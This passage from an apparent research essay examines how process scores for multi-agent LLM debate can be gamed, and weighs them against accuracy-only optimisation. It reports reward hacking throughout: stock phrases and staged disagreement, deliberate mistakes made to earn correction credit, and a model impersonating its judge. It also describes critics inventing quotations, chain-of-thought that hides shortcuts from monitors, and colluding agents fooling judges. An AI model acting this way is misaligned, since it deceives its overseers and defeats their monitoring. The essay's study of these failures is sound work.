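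Higher scores for discussion quality didn't always come with more accurate answers, however. On TruthfulQA, the prompt to evaluate peers raised rebuttal precision to 4.99, a gain almost three-quarters as large as TrueMAD's, but raised accuracy by only 0.08 points. An optimiser that rewarded rebuttal precision would still credit that prompt with most of TrueMAD's improvement.

TrueMAD also improved debates between agents that use different reasoning strategies, by 4.72 points per agent and 4.06 by vote. On AIME, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini agents from 62.87% to 67.31%. An accuracy-only optimiser that tried the advice stage would therefore favour keeping it. An optimiser that also penalised computation would keep it only if these gains outweighed the penalty for 48 extra calls per question.

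Engagement doesn't require agents to read everything their peers write. In CADRE, each expert receives a question from the Verifier but not the other experts' reports. When Shu and colleagues let the experts read one another's reports while revising, accuracy fell from 83.34% to 81.58%. They suspect that the experts agreed too early, which left the Verifier with less varied evidence.

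## How process criteria can be gamed

Scores for features such as precise rebuttals and specific questions began as ways to tell good discussions from poor ones. They may do this well as long as nobody optimises them. Once a designer rewards agents for a high score, they can raise it by adding the measured feature to their text without reasoning any better.

### How a reward removes information

Suppose half the replies in a set of debates engage with a peer's argument and the other half copy an answer. The words "I checked your working" appear in 60% of the engaged replies and 10% of the copied ones. A reply with these words is then an engaged one with probability

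$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86.$$

If a designer rewards the phrase, training will probably put it in every reply, because adding four words is much easier to learn than checking an argument. The probability then falls to 0.5, the value a reader would have assumed without the phrase. The share of replies with the phrase rises from 35% to 100%, which looks like a large improvement even though the agents may reason exactly as before.

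The harm from gaming a process score depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score also improves the reasoning. It usually does when a program checks every line of a formal proof, but for most process scores, imitating good reasoning is easier than improving it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reasoning that only simulates a derivation can earn the same reward as reasoning that derives the answer, and that this problem persists even when the reward covers individual steps.

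### Scripted agreement and staged disagreement

The simplest way to game a process criterion is to use the stock phrases it rewards. Zhu and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "I agree", and one of their agents used them while praising a false claim about the Moon. An optimiser could raise the peer-reference rate, another count of such words, by adding one line to the agents' prompt, without training them.

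A designer who worries about conformity might reward disagreement or changes of stance instead, but agents can fake these too. Suppose three agents all favour closing a city centre to cars, with a stance of 1 on the scale from −2 to 2. If they say so for three rounds, their engagement score is 0. If two of them instead pretend to start at −1, move to 0 and end at 1, and a judge gives every message a quality of 0.8, the group's final stance is the same but its engagement score is 0.8 × 4 / (3 × 2), or 0.53. That is roughly twice the averages that Pitre and colleagues found in political debates.

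Rewards for corrections create a similar incentive. In CADRE, the product-search system of Shu and colleagues, an expert scores 1 for a correction and only 0.3 for staying right. CADRE doesn't train its experts, so they can't learn to exploit this. But if a designer trained them on these scores, an expert would score higher by making a deliberate mistake and correcting it than by being right throughout. A bonus for right first answers would remove the incentive only if it exceeded the 0.7 difference.

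### Arguments written for an LLM judge

A model can learn what satisfies an LLM judge, even though the judge reads the whole argument and a few phrases may not be enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studies this process in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where the reward comes from another model.

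The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in AIME, a mathematics competition. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read each solution and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of verdicts that said it was. The judge stayed fixed during training and had no answer key, but could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The researchers used the key only for measurement.

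Reward and accuracy rose together at first, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while reward kept rising. The model had learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to impersonate the judge or a critic in inserted comments. It did the last of these about 90% of the time after 30% of training, and almost always after 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

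Two possible remedies did worse than this baseline. When the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, which suggests that a tidier format may not make reasoning easier to judge.

The judge in this experiment rated answers rather than the quality of reasoning, so the exploitation could be detected by checking its ratings against an answer key, which showed that the judge was increasingly wrong. A designer who trains agents against a judge of soundness or engagement has no such key and would see only the rising reward.

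### Stated reasoning and actual reasoning

A judge can assess only the reasoning that a model writes down. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can be sound without being faithful. In the pencil problem, for example, agent C could copy the answer 12 from its peers and then write a correct derivation. A judge would find no error in the derivation and could not tell from it that C had conformed.

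Models often don't mention what influenced their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models which reason at length are more faithful than the models they come from, but still far from perfect. They tend to reveal a shortcut when it takes many steps to work out, and to omit it when it is simple. Copying a peer's answer is about as simple as a shortcut can be, so models in a debate may often omit it.

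Training on results alone can also produce this gap. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model to repair code and rewarded it only for passing a set of visible tests. The model could either fix the code or write a table of the tests' expected answers. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it almost never mentioned the table in its reasoning.

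An obvious response is to penalise bad methods as well as wrong answers, as *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes for models that guess an answer and then verify it. Google ran an unintended test of a similar idea. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

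| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted the terms would have reported a 61% improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

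This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, deliberately included a monitor of the reasoning in the reward. Light training made agents more capable and better behaved. With more training, they still cheated, though less often, and stopped mentioning it.

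Rewarding stated reasoning can make it less truthful, but the effect depends on what the reward measures. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use no monitor, so the model has no forbidden words to avoid. The method made reasoning more consistent with the output and helped even in a model that had learned to hide things from a monitor. Consistency is weaker than honesty, though, because an agent can copy the answer 12 and then write a derivation of 12 without disclosing the copying.

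The problem may also grow when training doesn't reward the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make written reasoning less revealing. Better base models are more able to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

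### Using scores for selection or audit

Designers could use process scores only to choose among finished outputs or pipelines, not in training, so that the models can't learn new ways to fool the judge. But choosing the highest score is still optimisation, and it favours outputs that already fool the judge.

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment measured this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker model gave the probability that each was right. A best-of-$n$ rule draws $n$ solutions from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge likes most. If rank 1 is the judge's least favourite of $N$ solutions and rank $N$ its favourite, the chance of choosing the solution with rank $r$ is

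$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

A random draw from 50 solutions has a 2% chance of picking the one the judge scores highest. The chance rises to 18% with best-of-10 and 33% with best-of-20. Raising $n$ therefore increases the optimisation pressure on the judge without any training.

On ten programming problems, more selection raised the win rate (the judge's average confidence in the chosen solution) but lowered accuracy. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge's verdict, the win rate fell and selection no longer reduced accuracy. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, however, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. The main tests covered only 28 questions, which the researchers chose because the model often got them wrong, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

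One of their examples shows how a critic can help without reasoning correctly. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, and the solution used a formula guessed from one sample case. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6, but the true value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. One critique calculated 6 and so found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The second critique reached the correct conclusion from a wrong value, but a score based on the judge's verdict would give it full credit.

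An audit puts less pressure on a score than selection does, because the score doesn't decide which system is chosen. In the OpenAI study, a monitor that read only an agent's actions caught 60% of one type of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Google gave the Gemini run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Auditing preserves a useful signal, but it doesn't fix the problems it finds. If a designer keeps changing the pipeline until it passes the audit, the audit has become a selection rule.

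### Metrics held back from the optimiser

Another precaution is to reward some metrics and reserve others for checking. The DeepMind researchers used their answer key as a check, and Google compared the written reasoning with signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions. In both cases, the separate measure showed a decline that the rewarded one did not.

For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests using a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. This helps only if that judge and the training judge fail in different ways. If both prefer long or confident text, agents that learn to write it will score higher with both.

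A held-back metric also loses value each time a designer uses it to choose between pipelines. Suppose 20 pipelines are equally good and the metric has a standard error of three points. The top-scoring pipeline will score about 5.6 points above its true quality on average, because it is the luckiest of the 20. Testing it on a fresh set of questions would expose this luck but not a preference that the judges share.

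### Measuring influence by intervention

An agent can easily claim that a peer persuaded it. Researchers can test the claim by altering or removing the peer's argument and checking whether the agent's answer changes. This test is harder to game through wording alone, but it can also fail when used as a reward.

*Why2Speak* (2026) tested such a reward on single models that decide whether to act or abstain. The reward gave a model credit when its decision depended on its written reasoning, which the researchers measured by disturbing that reasoning. It made the reasoning no more faithful than an accuracy-only reward did, and it didn't increase the measured dependence. According to the paper, this is because disturbing the reasoning affects decisions mostly by disrupting its format. A model can therefore earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever it says. Results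 also varied more between repeated runs with the accuracy reward than between rewards, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

A better measure of an argument's influence would subtract the effect of irrelevant text written in the style of reasoning. In Hao and colleagues' experiment on misleading peers, a false argument made GPT-4o adopt a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points more often, and such irrelevant text did so by 13.8 points. About 60% of the argument's apparent influence could therefore have come from its form.

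The other 8.8 points came from the argument's content, which was false. Even a perfect measure of influence would therefore reward agents for misleading one another. A designer could instead reward agents for following sound arguments and resisting flawed ones, but someone would first have to know which arguments were sound. For mathematics, a program could insert known errors into correct solutions. Agents might then learn to recognise artificial errors, so the designer would also need to test them on natural ones.

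### Opposing agents as a check

Kenton and colleagues tried to protect their judge by adding an opponent. One agent, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, wrote a critique of it. The judge read both before deciding whether Alice's answer was right. If Alice's reward was $r$, Bob's was $1-r$. The same model learned both roles.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the judge remained about as good at recognising right answers. Part of this stability may come from slower training. Debate training used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so she had less opportunity to find exploits in the same number of steps.

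They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge was hardest to exploit when Alice could rebut Bob's critique, easier with a critique alone, and easiest with neither. Accuracy followed the same order. Training against the weak judge with a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy of training against the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

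The two studies differ on whether the critic needs to improve along with its opponent. At Arcadia Alignment, choosing stronger critiques added no clear benefit over an ordinary critic. In preliminary tests at DeepMind, training against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic. The results plausibly differ because Alice could learn to get past a fixed critic over many training steps, while Arcadia selected from a pool of existing solutions, so its agents had no chance to adapt.

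The opponent, Bob, protected the accuracy of the answers but not the quality of the discussion. He learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned in training to attack them because he was rewarded more for it. With the weakened judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered him in bold and capital letters.

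When critiques had no length limit, Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict them. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues also found critics winning with spurious objections, even as the answers became more accurate.

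Arguing for the truth also gave Bob little advantage. In a separate test, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the reward came from the answer key, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton treat Bob's conduct as mostly a secondary concern because they keep only Alice's first solution after training and discard the rest of the debate. Bob can therefore lie as long as Alice's solutions improve. A designer who wants people to read and rely on the discussion can't accept such lying. Even Alice's solutions may contain flawed reasoning, because the study measured only whether their final answers were right.

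Brown-Cohen and Kenton also note that the protection depends on both agents trying to win, since two colluding agents could fool the judge. Their reward discourages collusion because one agent's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative debate where the team shares a reward based on the judge's rating of its discussion, every agent gains when any of them fools the judge.

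## The case for optimising accuracy alone

A designer may reasonably prefer not to score agents' reasoning, because agents can game such scores in many ways. Defenders of accuracy-only optimisation also argue that users want right answers, that discussion is often not worth the compute it uses, and that optimising for accuracy on hard tasks already rewards sound reasoning.

The strength of these arguments depends on why someone cares about process. If good reasoning and real exchange matter as a means to more right answers, evidence that a pipeline gets just as many right without discussion undermines the case for discussion. But people may also need the reasoning itself to check a decision, judge whether to trust it, or contest it, and evidence of accuracy doesn't provide that reasoning.

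### Right answers are what users want

People who ask for a program want it to work, and a test can usually show whether it does. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning on reasoning works best with a checkable reward, which need only be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task. A checking program may misread an answer's format, but a designer can usually fix that. It is harder to settle whether a speaker has justified a claim, and even human raters using the same written scale often disagreed about this.

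Process scores are also expensive. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) says that human labels for each step of an agent's work are prohibitively costly and that models trained to score steps often fail on new tasks. In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges and two kinds of trained reward model on partly finished multi-agent runs. LLM judges generally did best, but the paper concludes that checking the process reliably in multi-agent systems is still an open problem.

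These difficulties vary with the task and with what the judge can read. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), an LLM judge scored mathematical plans and corrections using three to five expert-written criteria and a reference solution. Its scores agreed with human reviewers' more than 96% of the time in a sample of 10% of the cases. In *MAS-Loop* (2026), a small trained judge did worse than larger models when it saw only a team's design. When it could also read the record of the run, it matched or narrowly beat a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though this took about four times as many tokens.

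The high agreement in the mathematics test depended partly on reference solutions, which many tasks don't have. Li and colleagues built one such task from civil service exams. A model reads a passage and writes one correct summary and three tempting wrong ones. Many sets of options would be acceptable, so the output can't be scored against an answer key. Optimising for this task therefore requires a judge, and an LLM judge of finished work can be fooled just as a judge of reasoning can. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that using the same family of judges for training and for the final evaluation makes the test circular.

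Even with an answer key, methods with nearly equal accuracy can perform differently when conditions change. *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, the study that trained a program to remove links between debaters, reports that a large vote among three different models scored 62.5% on hard mathematics problems, while a full debate among them scored 62.2%. In an adversarial version of the test, the vote scored 18.0% and the debate scored 54.5%.

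Most of that protection may come from models reconsidering their own answers rather than from debating with peers. When each model repeatedly reconsidered its own answer before a vote, the group scored 52.8% in the ordinary test and 47.2% in the adversarial one. A defender of accuracy could also reply that the designer should have put adversarial questions in the tuning set, where an accuracy score would have shown the difference, though this advice helps only with changes the designer can foresee.

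### Discussion may not be worth its cost

Debate doesn't make the average agent more accurate if agents only count one another's answers. Three studies from 2026 go further and cast doubt on whether elaborate teams are worth building.

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, each write a draft answer to 270 questions. They compared four ways of choosing among the drafts and repeated the experiment three times:

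| Procedure | Model that makes the choice | Average tokens | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all five drafts directly | GPT-4o | 6,400 | 82.5% |
| Rank the drafts without names | GPT-4o-mini | 6,323 | 3.2% |
| Score each draft against criteria | GPT-4o-mini | 8,346 | 0.6% |
| Hold a debate between five defenders, one per draft | GPT-4o | 15,884 | 13.8% |

The gap is very large but weak evidence against debate. GPT-4o both chose the winning procedure's answers and judged which procedure had won, so it was partly judging its own choices. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same contests, it agreed with GPT-4o 68.4% of the time. The win rates add up to about 100%, so they look like shares of a four-way contest, in which an even result would be 25% each. Kaushal and Singh had a reference answer for every question but reported wins instead of accuracy.

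Unlike in standard debate, the agents here defend drafts assigned to them and never revise an answer. The experiment mainly shows that GPT-4o prefers its own direct choice to a choice made after advocacy. This result is awkward for anyone who distrusts LLM judges, because the winning procedure consists of an LLM judge.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. They compared six systems that automatically design teams of agents, including AFlow and ADAS, with a majority vote among five answers from one model. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the tasks covered graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, software repair and research in a large collection of documents. The vote usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where the automatically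 designed teams helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers then built a task that should suit a team. Each question gives a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor reached a profit target first or last. Agents can work on the investors separately before comparing them. With GPT-5, the vote scored 57.0%, and the best automatic system scored 6.0 points higher at 1.9 times the cost. A team designed by experts scored 96.5% for about the same cost as the vote.

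In that expert team, one agent looks up prices, another does the sums, and ordinary code coordinates them and picks the winner, without any debate. Its success shows the value of dividing work well, and it would have scored higher than every rival on an accuracy-only objective. The automatic systems failed to find anything like it. They had only 16 validation questions for this task, on which a score near 57% has a standard error of about 12 points, so they could hardly have detected small improvements during their search.

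Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined how the teams worked. They use the term "expensive witnesses" for agents that cost money but barely affect the result. In DyLAN, which selects agents with specialist roles, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Replacing the specialists with identical general assistants slightly raised accuracy in one test, from 53.4% to 54.4%. Seven of the 14 final pipelines produced by AFlow's search only ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

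Some of the evidence fits the earlier argument that cost penalties remove discussion. MaAS, which balances accuracy against cost, made a single direct call in 74.2% of its steps on document research. But MAS-Orchestra, which uses reinforcement learning, selected a debate component 84.9% of the time on science questions. Optimisation can therefore keep discussion whether or not it is useful, so a designer has to examine what the agents contribute to determine whether the discussion helps.

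### One model playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) questions whether a team needs separate agents when they all run on one model, as in most teams. That model can play every role in a single conversation, receiving the same role prompts in the same order. If it also reads the same history at each step, each message has the same probability as with separate agents, and so does the whole transcript. The proof assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input, that the choice of the next role depends only on visible text and tool results, and that both versions handle randomness in the same way.

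The experiments roughly confirm this. With GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks, AFlow's pipelines averaged 78.9% with separate agents and 77.7% with one model playing every role. The total cost fell from $6.28 to $4.09, assuming the model could perfectly reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. Pipelines from a new search method, OneFlow, averaged about 79% either way, and their cost fell from $2.14 to $1.71.

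This is an argument only against using separate agents, since the single model still writes the reviewer's criticism and the reviser's response. These pipelines beat a five-answer vote by about five points on average, but the model ran with its randomness set to zero, which may have made the five answers nearly identical and the vote unusually weak.

Applying the equivalence to debate also requires care, because the single model in the experiments keeps all the earlier text in its context, so a second debater would read the first one's solution before writing its own. A program would have to hide that text to keep the first answers independent. The proof doesn't cover teams that combine different models, and both defences of debate below use such teams.

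### When debate pays

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding whether another model's response contains an error, where two different models can plausibly help each other. A perfect judge that always sided with whichever of the two was right would reduce mistakes by 18 to 77%, depending on the pair and the task.

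They compared three kinds of debate. Competitive debaters defend opposite verdicts, and consensus-seeking debaters try to agree. Collaborative debaters add missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for flaws in their own claims, while a program checks that their quotations are exact. The score combines precision $P$ (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real errors that the team finds), and gives more weight to recall:

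$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

The table shows averages over ten runs. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
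| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beat the stronger model in three of the four rows, but pairing GPT-4o-mini with the much weaker Mistral Small did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. In a separate comparison at equal token counts, debate also beat repeated sampling from one model. It did not improve results on grade-school mathematics, where a single model already scored about 91%.

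Chen and colleagues explain the ranking with game theory. Competitive debaters want to win whatever the truth is, so they may settle into a pattern in which the judge learns nothing from their messages. Debaters who want to agree may suppress a disagreement that would have changed the verdict. But in the formal analysis they compare the worst stable outcome for competitive debate with the best one for the other two kinds, so the experiments are better evidence that the instructions matter.

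The other defence is the pruning study, *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. Its debates involve versions of Grok, GPT and Mistral over three rounds. Nine independent answers would be cheaper than such a debate, so the researchers allowed the vote more answers, up to about the same cost. The table gives accuracy for the best version of the vote on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Best vote | Full debate | Pruned debate |
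|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard | 64.0% | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.3% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.2% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

The researchers write that this "ends the debate" on whether multi-agent debate is valuable, but that claim is too strong. Each test set has only 100 questions, and the unrounded lead on MMLU-Pro is 0.16 points, or less than one question. The vote also cost about a fifth less on that benchmark. The leads of four and five points on the other two benchmarks are more convincing.

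The training reward in this study depends only on whether answers are right, yet the trained program kept an average of 15.8 of the 18 possible links between responses. When the researchers changed the reward to penalise links to an agent that already had the right answer, the program kept only 7.2 links on average and accuracy fell from 65.2% to 60.0%. So accuracy-only training can preserve discussion that improves answers.

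Both defences measure success by accuracy. They show that a designer who wants right answers should sometimes use debate and that good instructions for debaters can be worth finding, but not that the designer should add a process score to the objective. Recovery from wrong majorities in debates with high process scores is more direct evidence for adding one, though that comparison had its own problems.

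### Hard tasks may reward sound reasoning anyway

Defenders of accuracy-only optimisation can agree that reasoning matters but see no need to score it. If unsound arguments rarely lead to the right answer, rewarding right answers will favour sound arguments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea as a theorem about GRPO.

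Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound attempt ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and there are many attempts, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

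Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. Invented figures show how much the task matters. In both rows, 30% of attempts are sound:

| Task | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Average advantage if sound | Average advantage if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, easy to guess | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Open-ended problem, hard to guess | 0.9 | 0.02 | +1.37 | −0.59 |

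Training favours sound reasoning about twice as strongly on the open-ended problem. But the theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group, and a particular shortcut may succeed much more often than the group's average. In the multiple-choice row, attempts succeed 55% of the time overall. A shortcut that succeeds 80% of the time, such as copying a reliable peer, would have an average advantage of +0.50, so training would promote it. Training would discourage it only once the model's overall success rate passed 80%.

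This may be why correctness rewards worked well in self-debate training, which offered no such shortcut.

To test their theorem, Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on final answers. They counted an attempt as successful only if the final answer was correct and an LLM judge approved the reasoning. The trained model was more likely to produce at least one such success, whether it had one attempt or as many as 1,024. The result supports the argument in mathematics, but it relies on the kind of reasoning judge that defenders of accuracy-only optimisation mistrust.

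Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a less consistent effect across 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on final answers and measured two properties of its written reasoning:

- **Causal importance** is how much the model's answer depends on what it writes. A program cuts the reasoning short at each point and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. If it barely changes, the model had effectively decided before it started writing.
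- **Sufficiency** is whether the reasoning can stand alone. The program deletes the stated answer from the text, and another model then infers an answer twice, once with the question in view and once without it. The reasoning passes if the two answers match.

Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did at least as well as one that wrote its reasoning out. Where either measure ended high, writing out the reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 points.

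Final-answer training seems to improve written reasoning when the model needs that reasoning to solve the task. Models may not need it for a task that people find hard, and they will need it for fewer tasks if they become better at solving problems without writing out their steps.

Neglecting the reasoning can also lower accuracy. On eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, accuracy-only training levelled off at about 30%. Models first trained on a larger set of a stronger model's worked explanations, without its final answers, reached roughly 50 to 63% after the same kind of training. The explanations may also have taught them how to solve the tasks, so the gain may not come only from clearer reasoning.

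### Machine-checked proofs

The argument from hard tasks is strongest when the output is a proof in a formal language such as Lean, as it was for some of the AI-produced mathematics of 2026. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules and the stated assumptions. The proof is both the outcome and the reasoning, so grading one also grades the other. In the theorem, $\beta$ is therefore zero for the submitted proof.

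This guarantee covers the proof, not how the agents produced it. The proof can be sound even if one agent dominated the team and the others copied it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question. A valid proof can also be too long or obscure to show a reader why the result is true.

Without a checker, the same kind of work is much less reliable. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes three runs of a system that searched for a proof of an open problem and used only language models to verify its attempts. One verifier approved three claimed solutions that another rejected. The system required unanimous approval from three verifiers, which prevented a false announcement. But in 10 of 12 verifications, at least one verifier returned an error or an unreadable reply, which the system treated as a rejection, so it would have rejected even a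 correct proof in those cases.

A multiple-choice answer is at the other extreme. Someone who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the letter they choose includes no argument. Most uses of multi-agent systems fall between these extremes. A program that passes its tests, for instance, is better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct multiple-choice answer, but it may still fail on inputs that nobody tested.

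### Reasons that people can check

Suppose a team of agents decides claims for a public benefit correctly 95% of the time. A woman whose claim is refused can't tell from that figure whether her refusal is a mistake. If the decision states that her income was above the limit and gives the amount, she can compare the amount with her payslips and appeal if it is wrong. Higher accuracy would make such mistakes rarer but wouldn't help her find one in her own case.

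The studies that compare debate with voting don't address this need, because a vote that uses less computation or is more accurate is no easier to contest. The need alone doesn't justify debate either, since a single agent can also give reasons. Gaming is a more serious risk here than when process is only a means to accuracy. If agents learn to write persuasive but false justifications, people may trust wrong decisions more than they would with no explanation. Yu and colleagues also mention this danger.

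A defender of accuracy might suggest choosing the most accurate pipeline and asking a separate model to explain its answers. This can work when the claimant can check the explanation without knowing how the pipeline reached its decision, as she can with a statement about her income. It doesn't work if she wants to know whether the agents used a forbidden consideration, such as her nationality, because an explanation written afterwards could be correct and still leave that out.

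Designers may be able to get clearer reasons without giving up accuracy. Yu and colleagues also trained their model with a reward for the right answer plus a reward for either sufficiency or causal importance. Final accuracy stayed about the same, and rewarding one property generally improved the other. Sufficiency still improved under a stricter test that removed restatements of the question, so the model hadn't simply learned to repeat the question.

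Sufficiency is still far from soundness, because a false argument can get full marks if it points clearly to one answer. A similar reward for dependence on written reasoning also failed in the *Why2Speak* experiments. But where such a reward works without reducing accuracy, an accuracy-only objective gives the designer no reason to use it, even though the people affected by the decisions may need what it provides.
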